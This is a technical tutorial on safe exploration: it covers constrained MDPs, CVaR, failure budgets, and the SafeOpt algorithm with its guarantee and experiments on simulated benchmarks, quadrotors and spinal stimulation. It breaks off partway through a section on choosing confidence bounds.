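# Safe and efficient exploration: safe Bayesian optimisation, risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and constrained offline policy optimisation

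## The problem of safe exploration and how to state the safety requirement

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial when some trials can do harm. A robot that tunes its own controller may wreck its motor by trying a bad setting, and a program that adjusts the current of a brain implant may cause a seizure. Ordinary learning methods treat a bad trial only as information. Safe exploration methods try to limit the harm while still learning reasonably fast.

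Safe Bayesian optimisation tries only settings that it can certify as safe beforehand. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning takes bad outcomes into account as well as the average one. Constrained offline policy optimisation learns from records of past behaviour and keeps the expected harm under a limit. These methods define "safe" differently, so choosing between them starts with the safety requirement.

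### Why learning by trial conflicts with safety

The cart-pole is a standard exercise in control engineering. A cart runs on a rail with a pole hinged on top, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright while the cart follows a target position. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) use it as the teaching example in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review that covers 110 hardware studies. Their controller has four adjustable numbers, and they tune one of them between −10 and −2. In each trial, they set the number, run the cart for 30 seconds while the target jumps three times, and compute a score from the tracking error and the control effort. This doesn't require knowing the equations of motion. But some settings make the system unstable, and the cart runs off towards the end of the rail. On hardware, unlike in a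 simulator, this can destroy the motor.

Bayesian optimisation, a common tool for this job, chooses each new trial by balancing predicted score and uncertainty. Trying uncertain settings makes the search efficient but also dangerous, because nobody has yet checked whether those settings cause damage. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, warn that on real robots such methods can try parameters that destroy the machine.

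Mistakes are more serious with patients, and safe limits are harder to specify. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) studies the tuning of electrical brain stimulation, where slightly too much current in the wrong place can trigger a seizure. A patient's tolerance depends roughly on the charge delivered, which is proportional to the current multiplied by the length of each pulse. The boundary of the safe region is therefore curved, and separate fixed limits on current and pulse length would either exclude safe settings or allow unsafe ones. The boundary also differs between patients.

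*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in whatever environment they meet. Such an agent must try everything infinitely often, so it eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible. The proof assumes that the environment never reaches a point where near-maximal reward is guaranteed forever, since an agent that recognised this could stop exploring.

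The problem becomes tractable when the learner can use prior knowledge and doesn't have to find the global optimum. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) states that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Its method starts from a rough model of the system, a bound on the model's error, and at least one policy that stays within the safety limit, with some margin, under every version of the system that the bound allows. The rough model can come from a simulator or from old data. *Safe and efficient exploration in reinforcement learning* (Stojic, 2020) announces a talk by Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich on methods that aim at a "reachable optimum", which is the best setting that the learner can certify step by step from what it already has, without an unsafe trial. These methods will never find any better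 setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. On the cart-pole, the controller with its four numbers filled in is a policy. An episode is one complete run, here 30 seconds long. The reward is a number that measures how well the task went, and the cost is a separate number that measures harm, such as the time the cart spends too near the end of the rail. (Control engineers often use "cost" for the performance score itself.) The original SafeOpt algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation defined safety as performance above a critical value. Berkenkamp and colleagues generalised it to separate safety limits because performance and safety often conflict. For example, a controller that tracks the target very tightly may do so by moving the cart violently.

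The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \kappa$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $\kappa$ is the cost budget. Both expectations average over everything random in the episode, such as the starting position and the disturbances.

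A Gaussian process is a probabilistic model of an unknown function. Given the trials so far, it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every setting. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from it, at a rate that depends on the kernel, a function that encodes how strongly neighbouring settings resemble each other. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses the prediction and its error bar to assess a setting before anyone tries it.

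Regret measures the speed of learning. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, take for each trial the gap between its result and the result of the best safe action, and add up the gaps:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f(x_*) - f(x_t) \big)$$

Their motivating case is a clinical trial that searches for a drug dose. Each trial is a patient, so the sum measures what the participants lose while the researchers learn. A method that accounts only for the final recommended dose leaves out that loss. Losalka and Scarlett also describe a difficulty specific to safe learning, which is that widening the set of settings known to be safe is "purely explorative" and may take many trials with poor results.

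A learner can have low regret and still cause a disaster. Learning theory usually aims for regret per trial to shrink to zero over a long run, and one ruined motor has almost no effect on an average over a million trials. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make this objection in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and replace the sum of regrets with a product of probabilities. The chance of avoiding irreparable harm over the whole run is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. If each step is 99.9% safe, a run of a thousand steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do, and prove that in general a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes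 are harmless, the rate of asking and the excess risk over the mentor both fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers a sum, which can be read as the total amount of irreversible damage. This sum suits damage that accumulates, such as wear on a motor, while the product suits a single irreparable failure, such as the motor seizing.

### Safety during learning and safety of the final policy

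A method can break several carts during training and still produce a safe controller. The CMDP formulation allows this because it constrains only the policy that solves it. Safety during learning is a stronger requirement, which Vignola and colleagues write as $J_c(\pi_n) \le \kappa$ for every episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy the learner runs in that episode, before it knows the true dynamics.

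*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) draws a related distinction between feasibility and safety constraints. A feasibility constraint describes what makes a solution usable, such as a design requirement, and trying a setting that violates it has no serious consequence. Violating a safety constraint causes damage during the trial itself. For example, a controller that tracks too inaccurately for the customer is infeasible, while one that drives the cart into the end stop is unsafe. The learner needs to be confident before a trial only that the setting will satisfy the safety constraints.

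Much of the best-known work in safe reinforcement learning concerns the safety of the final policy. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training, after convergence, or not at all. Of the 18 online algorithms they list for the expected-cost formulation, one guarantees safety during training. Several popular ones, including constrained policy optimisation, have no theoretical safety guarantee either during training or after convergence. Newer methods, such as that of Vignola and colleagues, do guarantee that the expected-cost constraint holds in every episode, but readers should still check whether a paper on "safe reinforcement learning" addresses safety during training or only the safety of the final policy.

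### Four requirements and one example

Suppose the engineer has two candidate controllers for the cart. Policy A runs a little roughly and wears the bearings, at a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B runs cleanly with probability 0.95, at a cost of 0, and hits the end stop with probability 0.05, at a cost of 10.

B has the lower expected cost, 0.5 against 1 for A, so a cost budget of 0.75 would allow B and forbid A. An expected-cost limit constrains the average over many episodes, so good episodes can offset bad ones. This suits quantities that add up, such as energy use or wear. The limit is popular partly for convenience. Wachi and colleagues note that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing methods for reward carry over. Enforcing the limit throughout learning does not rule out bad episodes either, since a learner that ran B every time would always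 satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le 0.75$ and still hit the end stop about once in twenty episodes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\tau$ instead averages the outcome over the worst share $\tau$ of episodes. For the worst 10%, A scores 1. Half of B's worst 10% are collisions and the other half score 0, so B scores 5. The ranking is therefore reversed at this level. B looks worse than A for any $\tau$ below one half and better for any $\tau$ above it, so choosing $\tau$ requires a judgement about how much rare episodes matter.

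A safety requirement can also limit the probability of a bad outcome. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a constraint that keeps the probability of the total cost exceeding a threshold below some small number. Unlike CVaR, this constraint doesn't account for how far the cost exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 2, B exceeds it 5% of the time. If the collision cost 1,000 instead of 10, that figure would still be 5%, while the CVaR at 10% would rise from 5 to 500.

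The strictest common requirement is that, with high probability, no trial in the whole learning run is unsafe. Whether a policy meets it depends on the length of the run as well as the risk per episode. If an episode is unsafe when its cost exceeds 2, B stays safe for 100 episodes with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. To reduce the chance of any unsafe episode in 100 to 5%, the risk per episode would have to be about 0.05%, a hundredth of B's 5%.

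A more lenient requirement allows a fixed number of failures. If the engineer can tolerate up to ten collisions in 100 episodes, B meets the requirement with probability 98.9%.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode at most 0.75 | fails (1) | passes (0.5) |
| Average over the worst 10% of episodes at most 2 | passes (1) | fails (5) |
| No episode above 2 in 100, with probability at least 95% | passes | fails (99.4% chance of at least one) |
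| At most ten episodes above 2 in 100, with probability at least 95% | passes | passes (98.9%) |

An expected-cost method can meet a probability requirement if the engineer sets the cost to 1 for each time step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 limits the probability to 1%. Wachi and colleagues give a short proof. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea in a cost function that assigns almost 1 to unsafe states and a tiny negative value to safe states. If later steps count for slightly less than earlier ones, as they do in much of reinforcement learning, the probability can slightly exceed the limit, by an amount that shrinks to zero as the discounting is reduced to zero.

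The expected-cost version is sufficient for the probability limit, but it can also rule out policies that meet the limit. A policy that enters the unsafe zone in one episode out of 200 and then stays there for ten steps has only a 0.5% probability of any violation, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the budget.

Stating a safety requirement involves two further choices. The first is whether the limit applies to a total, such as energy use before the next charging station, or at every moment, as a speed limit does. Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations of safety constraints, some of which require compliance with probability one, and note that stricter formulations usually yield lower reward. The second choice is whether the threshold is absolute or relative to current practice. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva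 and Jensen (2026) consider a trial of a blood-pressure drug in which the new treatment must do at least as well as the standard of care, within a tolerance, for 99% of patients. No patient receives both treatments, so nobody can observe whether the requirement held. Avery and colleagues use earlier data to estimate an upper bound on what the standard treatment would have achieved, then compare the new result with that bound. Because the bound is sometimes too low, the algorithm has to aim for a lower violation rate than the user requested.

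### Failure budgets and crashes

When a failure has only minor consequences, forbidding it wastes information. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who learns to ride a bicycle and falls a few times, mostly without harm. Methods that tolerate no failure expand gradually from the first safe region and never cross an unsafe gap to a better one, while methods that ignore failures put no limit on their number. Kim and colleagues include the allowed number of failures in the problem's definition, with zero as a special case.

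Before each trial, the algorithm of Marco and colleagues sets a required probability that the trial will be safe. A failure raises this probability towards 0.99, and raises it more when few allowed failures remain. A stretch without failures gradually lowers it towards 0.01. When the required probability is above 0.5, the algorithm searches only where the model predicts safety with at least that probability. At or below 0.5, it may jump elsewhere, favouring places that look safe. Once the allowed failures are used up, it explores cautiously for the rest of the run.

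In tests with 100 trials and ten permitted failures, the algorithm averaged 90 safe trials on a six-dimensional benchmark and ended with a gap of 0.09 to the optimum, although results varied widely between runs. Two methods that do not track the failure budget averaged 61 to 68 safe trials and ended with gaps of 0.14 and 0.33. On a ten-dimensional benchmark the gaps were nearly equal (0.70 against 0.74 and 0.75), and the algorithm averaged only 28 safe trials, so it had typically used up its permitted failures long before the hundredth trial. Marco and colleagues also tuned a simulated cart-pole with 15 permitted failures in 100 trials, where a failure meant an emergency stop because the cart had strayed too far, and found a better controller than the other two methods did. A failure budget seems right for that case, where somebody has to reset the platform after a failure, but it would be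 wrong for the seizure.

Counting failures gives a minor violation the same weight as a severe one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead sums how far each trial falls below the safety limit, which makes sense if damage grows with the size of the violation.

Some failures also leave a run without a score. When an operator stops the cart after three seconds, the only result is that the run crashed. If such runs are dropped, the model has no record of the failure and the search may return to the same region. A fixed penalty score is easy to assign, but Stenger and colleagues caution that choosing a suitable one takes expertise, because a poor choice creates an artificial cliff in the data and a Gaussian process models smooth functions best. In *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems*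 (2022), the algorithm adds virtual data points for crashed runs before it updates the model, which Stenger and colleagues describe as filling the gap with pessimistic predictions from the model itself. *SLO-Guard* (2026) also uses crashes to guide the later search. It tunes software that serves language models, where a bad configuration can bring down the server. It first looks for configurations that run at all, then starts a model-based search from those. Such methods reduce the number of crashes, but they assume that a crash is tolerable.

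### What each method needs beforehand

Safe Bayesian optimisation addresses the strict requirement that, with high probability, no trial is unsafe. It needs a seed set, which is at least one setting known to be safe before learning starts. It also assumes smoothness, so that a safe result at one setting is evidence about nearby settings. The safety guarantee is invalid if this assumption is wrong. The method suits problems with few adjustable parameters and expensive trials. According to Stenger and colleagues, controller tuning typically involves fewer than ten parameters and perhaps tens of experiments, whereas deep reinforcement learning without a model of the system typically needs millions of interactions.

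Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning focuses on the worst fraction of episodes, usually through CVaR. It needs many episodes, including enough bad ones to learn from, so the bad outcomes must be tolerable or simulated. For the cart, that means a good simulator or a sturdy rail. The method would rank A above B, but only with data from B's collisions or a faithful simulation of them.

Constrained offline policy optimisation addresses the requirement that expected cost stay within a budget. It learns from logs of past episodes, which must record costs as well as rewards. The behaviour policy, which produced the logs, must have tried enough different actions to learn from. Wachi and colleagues call this approach inherently safe during training, because the learner doesn't act on the real system. The risk comes when the new policy is first used, since it may meet situations that the logs hardly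 cover, a problem known as distribution shift. A hospital with years of treatment records can train a policy this way without experimenting on patients, provided that the records include harms.

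## Running safe Bayesian optimisation step by step

Most methods for safe Bayesian optimisation descend from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt keeps a list of settings it has certified as safe, tests only settings on that list, and uses the results to add more. According to Stenger and colleagues, its way of identifying safe settings is still the most popular, and engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotational drives, a pendulum and legged robots.

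The user supplies a finite list $D$ of candidate settings, a Gaussian process prior (a kernel and a noise level), a seed set $S_0$, a safety threshold $h$ and a Lipschitz constant $L$. The constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change between nearby settings. In the original version, one unknown function $f$ is both the score and the measure of safety. The aim is to find a setting $x$ with a high $f(x)$ while keeping $f(x_t) \ge h$ in every trial $t$.

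### The loop

Each round starts by fitting the Gaussian process to the results so far. For any setting $x$, tested or not, the fit gives a prediction and a variance:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + s^2 I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + s^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x)$$

Here $y_t$ lists the measured scores, $s^2$ is the noise variance, $k_t(x)$ holds the kernel's similarity between $x$ and each tested setting, and $K_t$ holds the similarities among the tested settings. The prediction is a weighted sum of past scores.

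The algorithm then computes confidence bounds:

$$Q_t(x) = \big[\mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\;\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\big]$$

Sui and colleagues write the multiplier as $\sqrt{\beta_t}$. The algorithm intersects each new interval with all earlier ones for the same setting, so the interval never widens. The resulting interval runs from $\ell_t(x)$ to $u_t(x)$ and has width $w_t(x)$. The lower bound for each seed starts at $h$ because the user has vouched for its safety.

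The third step updates the certified safe set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{ x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \big\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two settings. The rule takes a certified setting, assumes that its true score is as low as the bound allows, and lets the score fall from there as fast as $L$ permits. Every setting where the score would still be at least $h$ joins the set. Since lower bounds never fall, the set never shrinks.

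Within the certified safe set, the algorithm marks the settings that might be the best one:

$$M_t = \big\{ x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x') \big\}$$

A setting drops out of $M_t$ once its most optimistic score is below the most pessimistic score of some other certified setting. The algorithm also marks the possible expanders, whose test might certify something new:

$$G_t = \big\{ x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in D \setminus S_t \big\}$$

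This formula is the same as the certification formula but uses the upper bound. The optimistic bound is safe to use here because a wrong guess about an expander only wastes one safe trial, whereas wrongly certifying a setting as safe could break the machine.

Finally, the algorithm tests the most uncertain setting in either group:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in M_t \cup G_t} w_t(x)$$

Choosing the most uncertain setting in the whole certified safe set would also be safe, but it would waste trials on settings that can neither be the best nor help expand the set. The user can stop when no setting in $M_t \cup G_t$ has a confidence interval wider than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$, and then adopt the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

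### A worked example

Suppose the candidate settings are 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75, the seed is 0, the safety threshold is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 2. After a few trials, the lower bound on the score at the seed is 0.6. The score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below 0 within a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.3. SafeOpt therefore certifies 0.15 and 0.30. If repeated tests raise the lower bound at the seed to 0.9, the certified distance grows to 0.45 and SafeOpt also certifies the setting at 0.45.

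Suppose the intervals then look like this:

| Setting | Interval | Width | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| 0.15 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.70 | no | yes |

The highest lower bound is 0.90, and the setting 0.45 can score at most 0.80, so it cannot be the best. It is still a possible expander, because a score of 0.80 there would certify every setting up to 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 as safe. The seed is not an expander, because even a score of 1.00 would certify settings only up to 0.50, short of the next setting at 0.60. SafeOpt tests 0.45, where the interval is widest. If the result narrows that interval to between 0.40 and 0.60, the new lower bound certifies settings up to 0.65, and SafeOpt adds 0.60 to the safe set.

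This order is typical. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that the algorithm explores almost exclusively at first, because the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the certified safe set. Once results near the edge approach the threshold, it alternates between testing the edge and refining its estimate of the best setting.

Now suppose the true Lipschitz constant is 4, and the score is 0.9 at the seed and falls at that rate. It crosses the threshold at 0.225, so it is −0.3 at 0.30 and −0.9 at 0.45. SafeOpt, still using a constant of 2, certifies 0.30 when the lower bound at the seed reaches 0.6, and 0.45 when the bound reaches 0.9. Both certificates are wrong, although the bound at the seed is correct throughout. Measuring the seed more precisely makes the error worse, because raising the lower bound extends the faulty extrapolation to settings farther away. With the correct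 constant of 4, the same two bounds would certify distances of 0.15 and 0.225, so only the setting 0.15 would join the safe set. Overestimating the constant is safe but slow, and may leave good settings permanently uncertified.

Few engineers know the Lipschitz constant of their system. Sui and colleagues offer a variant that also certifies a setting as safe when the Gaussian process's lower bound for that setting is at least $h$, and they note that in practice this rule can be used alone. The choice of kernel is then the only assumption about smoothness. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the version without a Lipschitz constant remains safe if the confidence bounds hold, but say it is difficult to prove that this version explores every reachable setting.

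Dropping the constant also complicates the search for expanders. For each candidate, the algorithm must assume that a test returned the upper bound, refit the model and count the newly certified settings. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, avoid most of this work by checking candidates in order of decreasing width and stopping at the first expander. Newer methods keep the three sets but compute them differently. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) looks for expanders among the certified settings that are closest to some uncertified setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces $L$ times the distance with a quantity computed from the kernel and the RKHS norm, which measures a function's complexity relative to the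 kernel.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee compares SafeOpt with the best that any equally cautious learner could do. Suppose a learner can measure $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ on a set $S$ of safe settings. In one step it can then certify

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \big\{ x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in S \big\}$$

Repeating this step from the seed set until it adds no new points gives the reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The reachable optimum, $f^*_\varepsilon$, is the highest score in that set.

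The theorem assumes that the seeds are safe, that $L$ is a valid Lipschitz constant, that the noise is bounded and averages to zero, and that the user knows an upper limit on the RKHS norm of $f$. The multiplier $\beta_t$ must follow a formula that depends on this limit. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these statements hold:

- every trial is safe, so $f(x_t) \ge h$ for all $t \ge 1$;
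- from some trial $t^*$ onwards, the recommended setting $\hat x_t$ satisfies $f(\hat x_t) \ge f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon$.

Both statements hold if every interval contains the true score in every round. The failure probability $\delta$ therefore covers both statements over the whole run. With $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of complete runs would contain no unsafe trial and end near the reachable optimum.

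However, $f(x)$ is the expected score of a setting. If the noise comes only from the sensor, the guarantee covers what physically happens in each trial. But if runs at the same setting differ physically, for example because of gusts of wind, a single run can still fall below the threshold even though the setting is safe on average. Policy B in the cart example could pass a test of its average score despite its collisions. An engineer who cares about single runs has to measure a quantity that accounts for this variation or leave a margin above the threshold.

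The number of trials $t^*$ is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t} \;\ge\; \frac{C\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\log(1+s^{-2})}$$

The quantity $\gamma_t$ is the most information $t$ tests could give about the function. It grows slowly because later tests mostly fall near earlier ones and add little new information. On a finite list of settings, it grows at most logarithmically with $t$, so the inequality eventually holds.

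While the certified safe set stays the same, the groups $M_t$ and $G_t$ can only lose members, and each test goes to the widest remaining interval. Berkenkamp and colleagues show that after $n$ such tests the widest interval is at most about $\sqrt{C\beta^2\gamma/n}$, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, as the error of an average does. Setting this width equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives $C\beta^2\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ tests. At that point, either the certified safe set grows or there is nothing left to certify at this accuracy. Each growth adds at least one setting, so the set can grow at most as many times as there are reachable settings, and the last round of tests adds the $+1$ in the bound.

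Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the right-hand side, because $\varepsilon$ is squared in the denominator. The required number of trials rises slightly more than fourfold, since $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ also grow with $t$. In return, the smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a more accurate answer and possibly a larger reachable set, because each certification step can reach a little further.

The bound is too large to be useful as a budget for real experiments. With a noise level of 0.1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 reachable settings, the right-hand side is about 173,000, and multiplying by the theoretical values of $\beta_t^2\gamma_t$ makes the required number of trials many times larger. Sui and colleagues ran their tests for 100 to 300 trials. The bound does show that the search ends and how the number of trials scales, and the theorem's safety guarantee applies from the first trial.

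### Why the best setting may be out of reach

The reachable optimum can be much worse than the global one because certification cannot cross a band of unsafe settings. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) mention a safe region disconnected from the seed's in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. A second seed on the other side of the band would solve the problem, if one is available.

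Exploration can also stop early even when every setting is safe. Certifying a neighbour at distance $d$ requires a score of at least $h + \varepsilon + Ld$, which is 0.4 in the example with a spacing of 0.15 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Suppose the true scores at the first five settings are 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30. The search then reaches setting 0.60, where the score of 0.30 is too low to guarantee that 0.75 can be certified, even if the score rises steeply beyond 0.60. With a spacing of 0.05, the requirement would be 0.2 and the search could continue. The reachable optimum therefore depends on the user's choices of $L$, $\varepsilon$ and the grid as well as on the system.

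For the same reason, the threshold can't equal the seed's own score. If it did, the lower bound at the seed would never rise above $h$, the certified distance would be zero, and the search would never leave the seed. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause encountered this problem when choosing a threshold for their quadrotor. The user therefore has to accept trials that are somewhat worse than the current controller.

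### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and Safe-UCB. GP-UCB, a standard method with no safety rule, always tests the setting with the highest upper bound. Safe-UCB does the same, but only among settings that SafeOpt's rule has certified as safe. The comparison with Safe-UCB is more informative because it isolates the value of deliberately testing expanders.

The first experiment used artificial functions that matched the assumptions exactly. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process over a square, divided the square into a 50×50 grid, and ran the safe algorithms from 100 random safe seeds per function, for 100 trials each. They estimated the Lipschitz constant from the slopes of several sampled functions. They measured regret as the gap between the reachable optimum and the best score found so far, which ignores the losses in the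 other trials. SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because its selection rule did not favour testing poor settings at the edge of the safe set, even when better ones lay beyond them. GP-UCB, which has no safety restriction, found scores above the reachable optimum, but a number of its trials were unsafe. The two safe algorithms very rarely tested settings that scored below the threshold.

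The second experiment recommended films from the MovieLens-100k data, which contain ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the person had rated the film below the average of all ratings. Sui and colleagues built the model from one group of users, tested it on others, and let the algorithms recommend only films that the user had rated. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. Across users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation considerably sooner than the other two algorithms. All three found a top-rated film quickly, which is easy when ratings take only five values. SafeOpt explored slightly more of the reachable set than Safe-UCB.

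The third experiment replayed recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had stimulated the spinal cord through implanted electrodes 351 times, covering 126 electrode configurations, and measured leg muscle activity. The goal was strong muscle activity. A response below a threshold counted as unsafe because bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. GP-UCB quickly violated the threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average responses were nearly equal and clearly better than GP-UCB's.

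These results are good evidence for restricting the search to certified settings, but weaker evidence for choosing SafeOpt over the much simpler Safe-UCB, since SafeOpt was clearly better only on the artificial functions. The rat experiment was also easier than a new treatment would be, because Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations themselves, whereas a physician would have to choose it before treating a new patient. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues later tested StageOpt, a variant that expands the safe set first and optimises afterwards, on people with spinal cord injuries. They report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found better stimulation.

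### Separate safety functions

Berkenkamp and colleagues separate safety from the score by giving each safety requirement its own function $g_i$, where $g_i(x) \ge 0$ means that requirement is met. For the cart, $g_1$ could be the smallest distance to the end stop during the run, and $g_2$ the motor's current limit minus the peak current. Each trial now returns a score and one measurement per safety function, and the Gaussian process models all of them.

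A setting joins the certified safe set only if every safety function allows it:

$$S_t = \bigcap_{i} \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \big\{ x' \in D : \ell^i_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \big\}$$

The evidence for different requirements may come from different neighbours. The possible maximisers depend only on the score. A setting is a possible expander if the upper bound of at least one safety function would allow a new setting to be classified as safe. That new setting may still fail another requirement, whereas StageOpt counts only new settings that would pass all of them. The next trial uses the possible maximiser or expander with the widest interval for any of the functions. A function measured in large units would dominate this choice, so Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions or their uncertainties first. The theorem still applies, with every trial safe under all the requirements.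 *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the same loop.

### The quadrotor tests

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause first tried the method on a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Safety was still defined by the score. The quadrotor had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. They tuned two gains of its position controller over a grid of 10,000 combinations, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. The starting controller was stable but slow. In 30 flights the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller and never tried an unsafe combination. The first flights tested gains close to the starting ones, later flights tested coarsely spaced gains to extend the safe region, and the last flights concentrated on gains around the best ones. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun in the corner of the grid where the model was most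 uncertain, and the gains there make the quadrotor unstable.

The second controller showed why separate safety functions matter. Its two parameters were a time constant, which sets how aggressively the quadrotor corrects its position, and a damping ratio. The score was the tracking error, with no penalty for violent control. Safety was defined by this score alone, so the algorithm certified more and more aggressive controllers because they tracked better. Aggressive controllers also amplify measurement noise, and the quadrotor crashed badly enough that Berkenkamp and colleagues ended the experiment. The earlier scores could not have predicted the crash, because the score drops abruptly where crashes begin. This drop violates the smoothness assumption on which every safety certificate depends.

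They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, since a quadrotor that is close to instability oscillates. Angular velocity increases gradually as the controller becomes more aggressive, so the model could detect the danger in advance. The algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it violated the limit, and improved the tracking by increasing the damping instead. A useful safety function has to get worse before an accident happens, and choosing one requires knowing how the system fails.

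In a third task, the quadrotor flew a circle of one metre radius at one metre per second, with limits on both tracking error and angular velocity, and again every flight was safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues then treated the speed as a context, meaning a condition the optimiser takes as given. A kernel over speeds let results at one speed inform predictions at similar speeds. They raised the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second by always flying at the highest speed for which the model could certify some parameters as safe. The best parameters became less aggressive as the speed rose, so the optimum for slow flight would have been unsafe at the higher speeds.

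All these experiments tuned two parameters, and none used the algorithm exactly as the theorem describes it. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant and used their judgement to fix the kernel's parameters in advance. In the first test, they also set $\beta$ to 2 instead of computing it from the formula.

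## Setting confidence bounds so that the safety guarantee holds

SafeOpt's safety theorem depends on the width β of its confidence bounds. If β is too small, the bounds can miss the true function and the algorithm may certify unsafe settings. If β is too large, the algorithm certifies nothing outside the seed set. The correct value depends on the kernel, the noise and the function's RKHS norm. Engineers rarely know that norm, so they have usually set β to a round number.

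### How to compute β

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a formula that follows from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{s}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K_t/s^2\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

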